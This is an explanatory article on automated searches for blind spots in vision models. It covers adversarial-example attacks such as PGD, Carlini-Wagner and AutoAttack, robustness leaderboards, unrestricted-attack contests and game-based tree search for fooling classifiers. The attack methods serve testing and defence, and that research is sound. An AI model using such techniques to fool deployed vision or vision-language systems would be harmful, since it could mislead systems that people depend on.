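# Automated search for blind spots in vision models with simulators and game theory

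## What a blind spot is and what it means to search for one

Automated search for blind spots tests computer-vision models by using a program, rather than a person, to look for images that a model gets wrong. The program may render scenes in a simulator, alter existing photographs or have another model write the tests. Some researchers treat the search as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models tested are mostly of three kinds. An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus". A detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can ask it how many buses are in a picture.

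Average scores are a poor guide to where these models fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each of which three annotators had independently answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% of them within three tries, and 27.5% of the counting questions.

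Both sets lean towards hard questions, because Su and colleagues removed items that models already solved and Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The results therefore show how severe some known blind spots are, but give little evidence of how common blind spots are. Performance is uneven across tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about which objects are closer or further left, against 87.2% for people (on partly different questions). In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the older GPT-5.5 did best of six models on 17 visual tasks but scored only 10.6%, while people averaged 96.1%, and it scored zero on 11 of the tasks. Nobody could predict this pattern from an overall score. Searching for blind spots by hand is slow, and people tend to check what they notice themselves.

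### Blind spots and adversarial examples

A blind spot is a describable set of inputs on which a model fails much more often than its average score suggests. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, put this formally. Given a classifier f and a set of labelled images D, a blind spot is a subset Ψ that a person can describe by a single concept and for which

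p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ),

where p is some measure of performance and D∖Ψ is the rest of the images. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, replace "much worse" with a number. They subtract the accuracy on the group from the accuracy on all images of the same class, and count the group as a weakness if the gap exceeds a threshold, for instance 20 percentage points. "Stop signs in snow" would pass if a detector found 90% of stop signs in general and 65% of the snowy ones.

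A set of failures alone does not meet this definition. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A search that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the classifier always fails on these pictures, when it may do no worse on them than on any other group. Drawing new images that fit the description and measuring accuracy on all of them, including the successes, avoids this error.

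The description of a blind spot can also be wrong. Johnson and colleagues gave 15 people sets of images on which a detector made many errors, asked them to describe where it went wrong, and then tested the descriptions on other images. Different people often described the same set differently. The number of images in a set that fitted a description was not significantly associated with whether the detector did worse on that kind of image.

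An adversarial example is a single input, chosen to make a model err although a person would still read it correctly. Most research has studied the norm-bounded kind, whose pixels differ from a given image by no more than a fixed distance. Let x be a photograph with the correct label y, δ a change to its pixels, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker looks for

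max L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and a typical limit ε is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images. Projected gradient descent is the standard algorithm for this problem.

An unrestricted example can differ from any given image by any amount, as long as people agree on the right answer. A photograph of an overturned bus can be one. If the model usually fails on overturned buses, the photograph also belongs to a blind spot, and it could arise by chance as easily as through an attack. By contrast, a faint pattern of noise that fools the model on one photograph may not belong to any group that anyone could describe.

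### Access, and two meanings of "adaptive"

With white-box access, a tester or attacker can use the model's internals and its gradients, which measure how a small change in each input value affects the output. With black-box access, they see only the outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists grey-box access, which is partial, and no-box, where the attacker has no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it. Researchers mostly assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate estimate of how robust a defence is.

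The word "adaptive" has two unrelated uses in this field. One describes an attack designed against a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again from the new version.

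Adaptive search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one, whether or not there is a defence. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to find questions that a vision-language model gets wrong. As training goes on, the questions shift to finer details and new combinations of skills. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) contrasts this kind of search with "passive mining", which sorts through labelled data for errors. Its active loop started from a list of suspected weaknesses, rewrote each one over successive rounds, and found failures in categories missing from the list, such as gibberish arithmetic.

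### The rules of the game

Whether a failure matters for security depends on who could cause it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defences rarely answered this, and proposed that each should state its rules as one would for a game. What does the attacker want: one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), or any wrong label? What does the attacker know about the model, and how many queries can they make? Who moves first? A defender who sees the attack method in advance can train against it, whereas one who moves first has to prepare for all of them. And what may the attacker change? Here they distinguish five cases:

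- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an image and may make only changes that a person cannot detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker receives an image and may change it visibly as long as the content survives. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture, since the viewers will put up with it.
- **Non-suspicious input.** Anything goes that looks real to a person, such as a disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and a guard.
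- **Content-constrained input.** The input has to carry some payload, as a spam image has to carry its advertisement.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may present anything at all, for instance to the face lock of a stolen phone.

Norm-bounded attacks come closest to the first case, for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real example. An attacker often gains something from subtlety but would usually accept a more noticeable change. Their best-known illustration is the stop sign, which researchers had used to motivate small perturbations by imagining a vandal who alters it imperceptibly so that a self-driving car misses it. The vandal could instead knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing one anyway.

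The norm is also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hardly noticeable, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues showed how little a norm-bounded defence might cover by testing the strongest one then known for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. When they altered only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, the defended model got none of the images right. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six queries.

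They add a cruder "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered, ordinary images until the model errs on one. Many defences lower accuracy on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, recorded in the paper that he disagreed with the weight the others gave this point. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and carry them over to other models. Some attacks reach only a tiny part of the input space and still succeed nearly every time.

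The norm-bounded problem is popular largely because nobody has to check the altered photographs by eye. If the change is small enough, the original's correct label still holds. Goodfellow and his earlier collaborators meant it as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that solutions would generalise. Gilmer and colleagues judged that, by 2018, the solutions had not. They also argued that the problem is a poor model of real attackers. That argument rests on a failure to find examples, so a good example could overturn it, and it doesn't rule out using small perturbations as a scientific probe.

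Requiring stated rules is now standard. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls these rules a threat model, which covers the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one a defence makes no claim that an experiment could refute. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by similar criteria in its official terminology. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that success rates from different threat models therefore cannot be compared.

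### Bird or bicycle

Two months after Gilmer's paper, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), again including Goodfellow, proposed a contest without the norm limit in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. The task, telling a bird from a bicycle, is trivial for people. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". On a private set of clean images, the model could abstain at most 20% of the time and had to be right on the rest. It could abstain on any image from an attacker, but a single confident mistake would break it. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money.

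*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers would have full white-box access to the model. They could photograph a bird, render one in 3D, edit a composite or use a generative model. Such images could not simply inherit the label of an original image, so people had to label them. At least three paid labellers would look at each image, and it would count only if all of them were sure that it showed one class and not the other. The object also had to be real or a photorealistic rendering, and to fill at least half of the image with no part cut off or hidden. These rules make the labels very reliable, but they also exclude the half-hidden bicycles that car cameras record every day.

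The main contest seems never to have started. The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. An ordinary undefended network scored 100% on clean images and 1.6% against one of the pixel attacks. The scoreboard in the project's repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists a model that Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted in December 2019, which scored 100% on everything. The organisers posted a notice that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome*, an index of open-source software, dates the notice to April 2020. The code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's listing, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, and the notice gives no sign of a launch.

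It is unknown how Qin and Uesato's model would have done in the harder game, where people could submit any bird image they liked. Its perfect score is little evidence, because Brown and colleagues had already pointed out that a trivial trick, adding random noise to the input and rounding the outputs to 0 or 1, stops both pixel attacks without making the model any better at recognizing birds.

A later contest did run, and is described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021). About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions, altering photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. In the final round, five annotators voted on whether each altered image still showed the same thing. Teams could make changes of any size, but the scoring rewarded image quality, and the winners went back to looking for the smallest L-infinity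 change that would fool the models. Removing the size limit was evidently not enough to get teams to search for new kinds of image.

### The four parts of a search

Any automated search needs a space of possible inputs, a way to produce an input from that space, a test oracle (whatever determines the correct answer), and a rule for choosing the next test. For example, a tester might want to know whether a classifier that labels ordinary photographs of school buses well also correctly labels buses in unusual poses.

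The search space consists of scene parameters, the settings from which a simulator's renderer computes the image a camera would see. For one bus against one background, three angles of rotation in steps of ten degrees give 36 × 36 × 36 = 46,656 combinations, though many orientations appear twice. Adding ten camera distances and ten light directions brings the total to more than 4.6 million.

The tester knows that the scene contains a school bus, but that label can't always serve as the oracle, because some poses make the bus unrecognizable. From directly below, it looks like a dark rectangle with wheels, and from far enough away it looks like a yellow dot. A person would not confidently call either one a school bus, so a classifier's failure to do so is not an adversarial example. The tester has to exclude such poses in advance or have people check the failures.

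For the last part, the tester could try every combination on the grid or draw poses at random. An adaptive search would start from a pose at which the classifier's confidence in "school bus" is fairly low, tilt the bus a little each way, keep whichever tilt lowers the confidence most, and repeat. This usually reaches a failure in far fewer renders, but the failures it finds cluster together, and their number can't be used to estimate how often the classifier fails. To establish a blind spot such as "buses on their sides" from one failure, the tester still has to draw fresh poses that fit the description and count successes as well as failures.

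| Part | Norm-bounded attack | Bird-or-bicycle contest | School bus in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space of inputs | All images within ε of a photograph | Any clear image of a bird or bicycle | Pose, distance, light |
| Way to produce an input | Change pixel values | Photograph, render, edit or generate | Render the scene |
| Test oracle | Label of the original photograph | Unanimous human labellers | The object in the scene, plus human checks |
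| Rule for the next test | Usually follow the gradient | The attackers' choice | Grid, random draws or adaptive search |

The value of such a search depends on three questions, the first of which is whether it covers the space. Plumb and colleagues could measure this only by planting the blind spots themselves. They trained classifiers on synthetic shapes with deliberately wrong labels for chosen combinations, such as a square together with a circle, and counted how many of the planted blind spots each method found. For an ordinary classifier, nobody has a full list of blind spots, so when a search finds none, the model may be good or the search may have looked in the wrong place.

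A failure is valid only if people agree on the right answer for the image, but a search that pushes towards low model confidence will drift towards images on which people disagree.

Failures found in a simulator may not occur outside it. The difference between a model's behaviour on simulated inputs and on real ones is the simulation gap. A classifier may fail on a rendered bus in any pose because the paint looks like plastic. The pose matters too, because real buses do end up on their sides after a crash but very rarely hang nose-down in mid-air.

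## How norm-bounded adversarial examples are found, and what their scores predict

Programs find norm-bounded examples more reliably than any other kind of adversarial example. Given access to a classifier's internals, a standard program searches for small pixel changes that fool it, and the tester doesn't have to choose any settings. Researchers also rank defended models by how well they withstand these programs, so it matters how the programs work and whether a model with a good score also avoids other failures.

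### Distances between images

To a program, a colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Carlini and Wagner describe three common distances between two such lists in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). These are L2 and L-infinity, as defined earlier, and L0, which is the number of pixels that differ. L2 and L-infinity both come from one formula for the size of a change v:

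‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Setting p = 2 gives L2. As p grows, the largest term dominates the sum and the result approaches L-infinity. If three grey pixels change by 3, −4 and 0, the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is 5 and the L-infinity distance is 4.

An attacker can turn a few pixels from black to white under a tight L0 limit, or change every pixel only slightly under a tight L-infinity limit. Carlini and Wagner don't take a position on which distance metric is best.

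### Projected gradient descent

As before, the attacker maximises the loss L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The loss is a proxy for the attacker's actual goal, which is to change the predicted label. The label changes abruptly, so it can't be used to work out which small changes to the image bring it closer to flipping. The loss changes gradually, and its gradient shows how to alter each pixel value to increase it slightly. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

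The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method. For an L-infinity limit, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back inside the limit. The procedure runs as follows:

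1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the limit.
2. Run the model forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient.
3. Raise each value by α if its gradient is positive, and lower it by α if its gradient is negative.
4. Pull any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 255 back into that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the model still gives the right label, try again from another random start.

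Here is one step with a limit of 8/255, or 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and a step size of 2. The pixel values and gradients are invented.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 200 | 4 |
| Permitted range | 92 to 108 | 192 to 208 | 0 to 12 |
| Value after the random start | 107 | 195 | 1 |
| Gradient | +0.03 | −0.0002 | −0.01 |
| Value after the step | 109 | 193 | −1 |
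| Value after projection | 108 | 193 | 0 |

Pixel A's gradient is 150 times as large as pixel B's, yet both move by 2, because the L-infinity limit lets every pixel change by the same amount and there is no benefit to using less. Pixel A is now at its limit and will stay there unless its gradient changes sign. Under an L2 limit, the projection would instead scale down the whole change until its length was back within ε.

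Projected gradient descent (PGD) isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, since the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

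They also used PGD to train more robust networks, a method known as adversarial training. It seeks the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD, then trains the network to label the attacked versions correctly. The paper's best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. With perturbations limited to 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

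### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) writes this as

min D(x, x + δ) such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

where D is one of the three distances, C is the label that the model gives, and the last condition keeps the pixel values valid. The attack is also known for its loss, which uses the logits, the raw scores z that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. In the version for any wrong label, the loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive exactly when the model errs.

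Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each of the three distances and tested them on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. The defence had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. Accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower it.

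### AutoAttack

Many defences published by 2020 claimed robust accuracies that later attacks lowered. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed much of this on badly chosen PGD settings and on two flaws in PGD itself.

One flaw in PGD is its fixed step size. Its progress usually stalls after a few steps, so running it for longer adds little. The other flaw is the cross-entropy loss. When a model assigns the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the model's logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, but only 40.22% against Croce and Hein's full test.

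That test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It begins with steps of 2ε and stops at fixed checkpoints to review progress. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest.
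- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that gets a wrong label, aimed at nine classes in the same way.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

In its basic form, the new loss is

−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct class's logit, max z_i is the highest wrong one, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflated logits no longer hide the gradient.

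An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance and used the same ones for all datasets, models and norms, so AutoAttack needs no tuning. Using different attacks compensates for this, because each one did much worse than the best one on some model. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the new loss.

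For 48 of 49 defended models that involve no randomness, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For the other model, its figure was 0.03 points higher. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture about PGD thus held up well for their own kind of network and badly for several others, mostly ones whose defences interfere with gradients.

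Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences. An attack designed for a specific defence can still be stronger.

### RobustBench and the current scores

*RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to rank models by robust accuracy at fixed perturbation limits. Its rules exclude models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because such defences often make gradients harder to follow without adding much robustness. It also accepts results from attacks fitted to a particular model, so that it can list the best known estimate for each one.

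AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 models from the leaderboard and gives these top scores:

| Test | Limit (L-infinity) | Best robust accuracy | Same model on ordinary images | Best ordinary model on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
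| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Both leading models date from 2024, and the leaderboard lists nothing newer, so stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted. On CIFAR-10, the best score has risen by about 31 points since Mądry and colleagues' network. On ImageNet, the leading model misclassifies 21.2% of images without an attack, and the attack adds another 16.7 points.

Defended models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel found that they scored on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. All of the ImageNet comparisons use the same design, but about half of the comparisons across the leaderboard use a similar one because nobody had published a figure for the exact design.

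### Why these methods matured

Several features of the norm-bounded problem made this progress possible, and a search over scenes lacks most of them.

A single formula defines the set of permitted images, and a program can move an image from outside the set back into it with a line of arithmetic. A simulator's settings also have ranges, such as 0 to 360 degrees for a rotation, but no formula separates the poses in which people can recognise a school bus from those in which they can't.

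One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. In a scene search, the gradient would also have to pass through the renderer. Ordinary renderers produce only an image, without gradients, and a pixel's colour jumps when the edge of an object moves across it. But scene searches have far fewer settings to explore. The school bus search had only five, so a tester can make good progress by trying combinations.

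A norm-bounded adversarial example keeps the original image's label, because researchers assume that such a small change doesn't alter the correct answer. A scene search has to check for each failure that the label is still correct, or rule out doubtful scenes in advance.

Nearly everyone who studies norm-bounded attacks uses the same few limits on perturbation size, so a score from 2018 can be compared with one from 2026. The problem is standard enough that *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes L-infinity adversarial training as an exercise. The AI system may rewrite the training procedure, but the data, networks and attacks are fixed. Changes to a scene have no such shared limits, because nobody has agreed on how many degrees of rotation are equivalent to a metre of distance or a darker sky.

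### What a norm-bounded score predicts

A high score would be more useful if it also meant a model was robust to other kinds of changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with each network trained against one of eight attacks at a particular strength. They measured the networks' robustness to six attacks outside the usual L-infinity and L2 tests: a different norm (L1), elastic warping, altered JPEG compression, fog, snow and a patterned texture called Gabor noise. On their scale, 100 means a network does as well against an attack as the best networks trained specifically against it.

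An undefended network scored 7.3 against L-infinity attacks and averaged 14.0 against the six others. Training with an L-infinity limit of 4 (out of 255) raised these scores to 72.1 and 42.3. A limit of 16 raised the L-infinity score further, to 89.1, but lowered the average for the other attacks to 37.5, and a limit of 32 lowered that average to 31.8. Someone comparing only L-infinity scores would choose the network trained at 16 over the one trained at 4, which did better against the other attacks. Training against L2 attacks carried over better, with an average of 50.7.

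Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the benchmark in 2023 under the same title. They built 19 attacks. The main score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy against eight of them: elastic warping, JPEG, snow, Gabor noise, wood-grain rings, coarse pixels, coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope") and horizontal bars with shifted colours ("glitch"). Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that turns an image x and some hidden settings δ, such as the brightness of each snowflake, into a new image. The functions are differentiable, so PGD can search over the settings instead of the pixels.

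The attacks were not guaranteed to preserve an image's correct label, so Kaufmann and colleagues paid people to check. The majority answer of four raters was correct for 95.4% of the original images and 91.2% of the attacked ones. The main exception was the glitch attack, at 80.2%, where raters called 16% of the images too corrupted or ambiguous. Some of the models' errors on glitch images are therefore not clear failures, but people still did far better than any model.

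| Model | Ordinary images | L-infinity PGD at 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

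Among adversarially trained models, those with higher norm-bounded scores tended to have higher UA2 scores. Across all kinds of model, the correlation was weaker. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails on every image under the L-infinity attack, yet its UA2 score is nearly twice that of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled images, had the highest UA2 score of all the models, even though it had no adversarial training.

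DINOv2's lead may be inflated because the eight UA2 attacks rely on plain PGD. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced plain PGD with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's L-infinity score fell from 15.3% to zero, while the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50's score fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The UA2 scores of other models without adversarial training could be inflated too. Rerunning the benchmark with Auto-PGD would settle this. Until then, the claim that such models rival adversarially trained ones on unforeseen attacks is shaky. The 2019 result about overly strong L-infinity training is safer, because it compares networks that all had the same kind of training.

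These figures all concern worst cases, but many blind spots are found by chance. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks with random settings instead of optimised ones, and the ordinary ResNet-50 got 55.2% of images right, against 40.6% for the L-infinity-trained one. Both networks kept roughly three quarters of their clean-image accuracy under these random attacks, so the gap doesn't mean that adversarial training made the network especially sensitive to random snow or warping. The L-infinity-trained network started from a much lower accuracy, and its extra robustness did nothing to make up for that. It also did worse than the ordinary network on ImageNet-C, a standard set of images with common corruptions.

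The benchmark also indicates how much less effective a search is without gradients. In one comparison, a random grid search over the attack settings, with 1,000 tries per image, left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient-based search lowered it to 7.2%. A tester who had only the random search would have thought the model fairly robust. The gap between the two searches should be smaller for a scene with five settings than for a picture with thousands of adjustable snowflakes, but it grows as a simulator adds more objects.

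*Auto-ART* (2026) attacks ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, at several limits under the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. It argues that testing under several norms exposes worst-case failures that a single norm hides. Like ImageNet-UA, it alters existing pictures, so neither test gives direct evidence about whether a model will recognize a bus seen from an odd angle.

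### A minimum test, or the wrong test?

One reason to keep the norm-bounded problem is that an attacker with no limit can also use every image within 8/255 of a photograph. A model that fails on these images therefore can't be robust to an unlimited attacker, and the tester can learn this without paying anyone to check labels. The test has also exposed bad defences. For 13 of the 49 models that Croce and Hein examined, the reported robustness was at least 10 points too high. Mądry and colleagues saw robustness to such well-defined attacks as a stepping stone towards models that resist attacks in general.

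A model that passes, however, may still fail on changes larger than the limit, as Gilmer and colleagues' defended digit classifier did when they drew a line across the image. Few real attackers need to keep their changes that small. Researchers who compete on the score also have a reason to make choices that hurt the model in other ways, such as giving up accuracy on ordinary images or training at a limit so high that robustness to other attacks falls.

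The objections are mostly to using the score as a goal, and it is still useful as a check. Anyone who claims that a classifier withstands attackers should have to run AutoAttack, because it takes little compute and a bad result refutes the claim. Ranking models by the score is harder to justify, especially for people who worry more about accidents than attackers. A more basic limitation for finding blind spots is that the method can show that almost any photograph of a bus has a misclassified near-copy, but it doesn't describe the kinds of bus that the model gets wrong.

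## Theory of search as a two-player game, with guarantees

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe on images close to a given photograph. Researchers in formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs, have tried to build searches that can prove this. One group treated the search as a game between two players. Another tried every image that a given transformation, such as rotation, can produce. Both had to deal with the rapid growth in the number of possible inputs.

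### A game played on one photograph

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, described a game whose two players are both parts of the same program. The game starts from a photograph. Player I picks a feature of the image, and player II picks pixels in that feature and makes them brighter or darker. The program then runs the classifier on the new image. The players repeat these moves until the classifier gives a wrong label or the image is further than a set distance d from the original.

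The program has access only to the classifier's outputs, so it finds image features with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), an older algorithm that uses no neural network. SIFT looks for spots that are darker or lighter than their surroundings. Each spot, or keypoint, has a position, a size and a strength. The keypoints don't cover the whole picture, so the program spreads a bell-shaped probability curve around each one. It can then pick any pixel, but it most often picks pixels near strong keypoints. This approach assumes that a classifier is most fragile in the places that also stand out to people.

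If x is the original image and x′ the image at the end of the game, the reward is

1 / ‖x′ − x‖.

The reward for an adversarial example at distance d is 1/d, so it is 0.5 at distance 2 and 0.25 at distance 4. If the game ends because the image has gone too far, the reward is less than 1/d, which is lower than the reward for any success.

Player I always seeks a high reward. Wicker and colleagues define three versions of player II: a cooperator that also seeks a high reward, an adversary that seeks a low one, and "nature", which chooses at random. Player II cooperated in all their experiments. Two players with the same goal amount to a single searcher that picks a region and then a pixel in it, so what they tested is barely a game. The classifier is fixed in all three versions and isn't a player, whereas in the next section's games it can respond.

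### Monte Carlo tree search

The possible games form a tree. The original photograph is the root, each move leads to a new node, and each path down the tree is one game. The tree is too large for any program to visit every state. For ImageNet pictures, Wicker and colleagues estimate roughly 50,000^100 states, or about 10^470, because there are some 50,000 values to change and a game may last 100 moves. For small pictures such as MNIST digits, they estimate 1,000^20, or 10^60.

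Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games, builds only the promising parts of the tree. It repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move down the tree, favouring nodes that have led to good results or that the program has rarely tried, until reaching a node with no children.
2. **Expansion.** Add that node's possible next moves to the tree.
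3. **Simulation.** From each new node, play random moves until the game ends. Player I picks keypoints in proportion to their strength, and player II picks pixels using the probability curves.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add the reward to the running total of the new node and of every node above it, and add one to their visit counts.

After a set time, the program commits to the root's child with the highest average reward, makes it the new root, and continues the search from there.

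The selection step has to balance good results so far against moves that the program has hardly explored. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, extended the game and built a tool called DeepGame. Their version records distances rather than inverse distances, and gives each child the weight

d · v / r + √(2 ln V / v),

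where V is the number of visits to the parent, v the number of visits to the child, and r the sum of the distances at which games through that child ended. The first term is large when those distances are short. The second is large when the child has had few visits.

Suppose that d is 10 and that the program has visited a node 20 times. Sixteen visits went to child A, with an average distance of 5, and four went to child B, with an average of 8. Child A gets a weight of 2 + 0.61 = 2.61, and child B gets 1.25 + 1.22 = 2.47. DeepGame chooses at random in proportion to the weights, so it picks A about 51% of the time. It still picks B often, even though B looks worse so far, because four visits are too few to rule it out.

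Once the tree is complete, the search is certain to have found the best strategy. In practice, Wicker and colleagues stopped when the best result had not improved for a fixed number of rounds, such as 10 or 20. In two MNIST examples they show, the search settled on a two-pixel change in fewer than 50 rounds, and they confirmed that these changes were the best possible. On larger problems, a search that has stopped improving may be stuck on a strategy that is not the best.

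### How well the game found adversarial examples

Wicker and colleagues compared their program with two white-box attacks, the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack). JSMA uses the network's derivatives to find the most influential pixels and changes those. On 1,000 MNIST digits, with a time limit of one minute each, the game changed 14.1 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner's paper reported 8.5 for their own attack and 17 and 20 for two variants of JSMA. So without access to the network's internals, the program changed fewer pixels than JSMA but clearly more than the Carlini-Wagner attack, although the networks were not the same.

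The corresponding CIFAR-10 figures were 9 for the game, 5.8 for Carlini-Wagner, and 25 and 20 for JSMA. The first two are in different units, because Wicker and colleagues counted colour values, three per pixel, while Carlini and Wagner counted pixels. In colour values, the Carlini-Wagner figure is between 5.8 and 17.4, so the game's 9 may be the better result.

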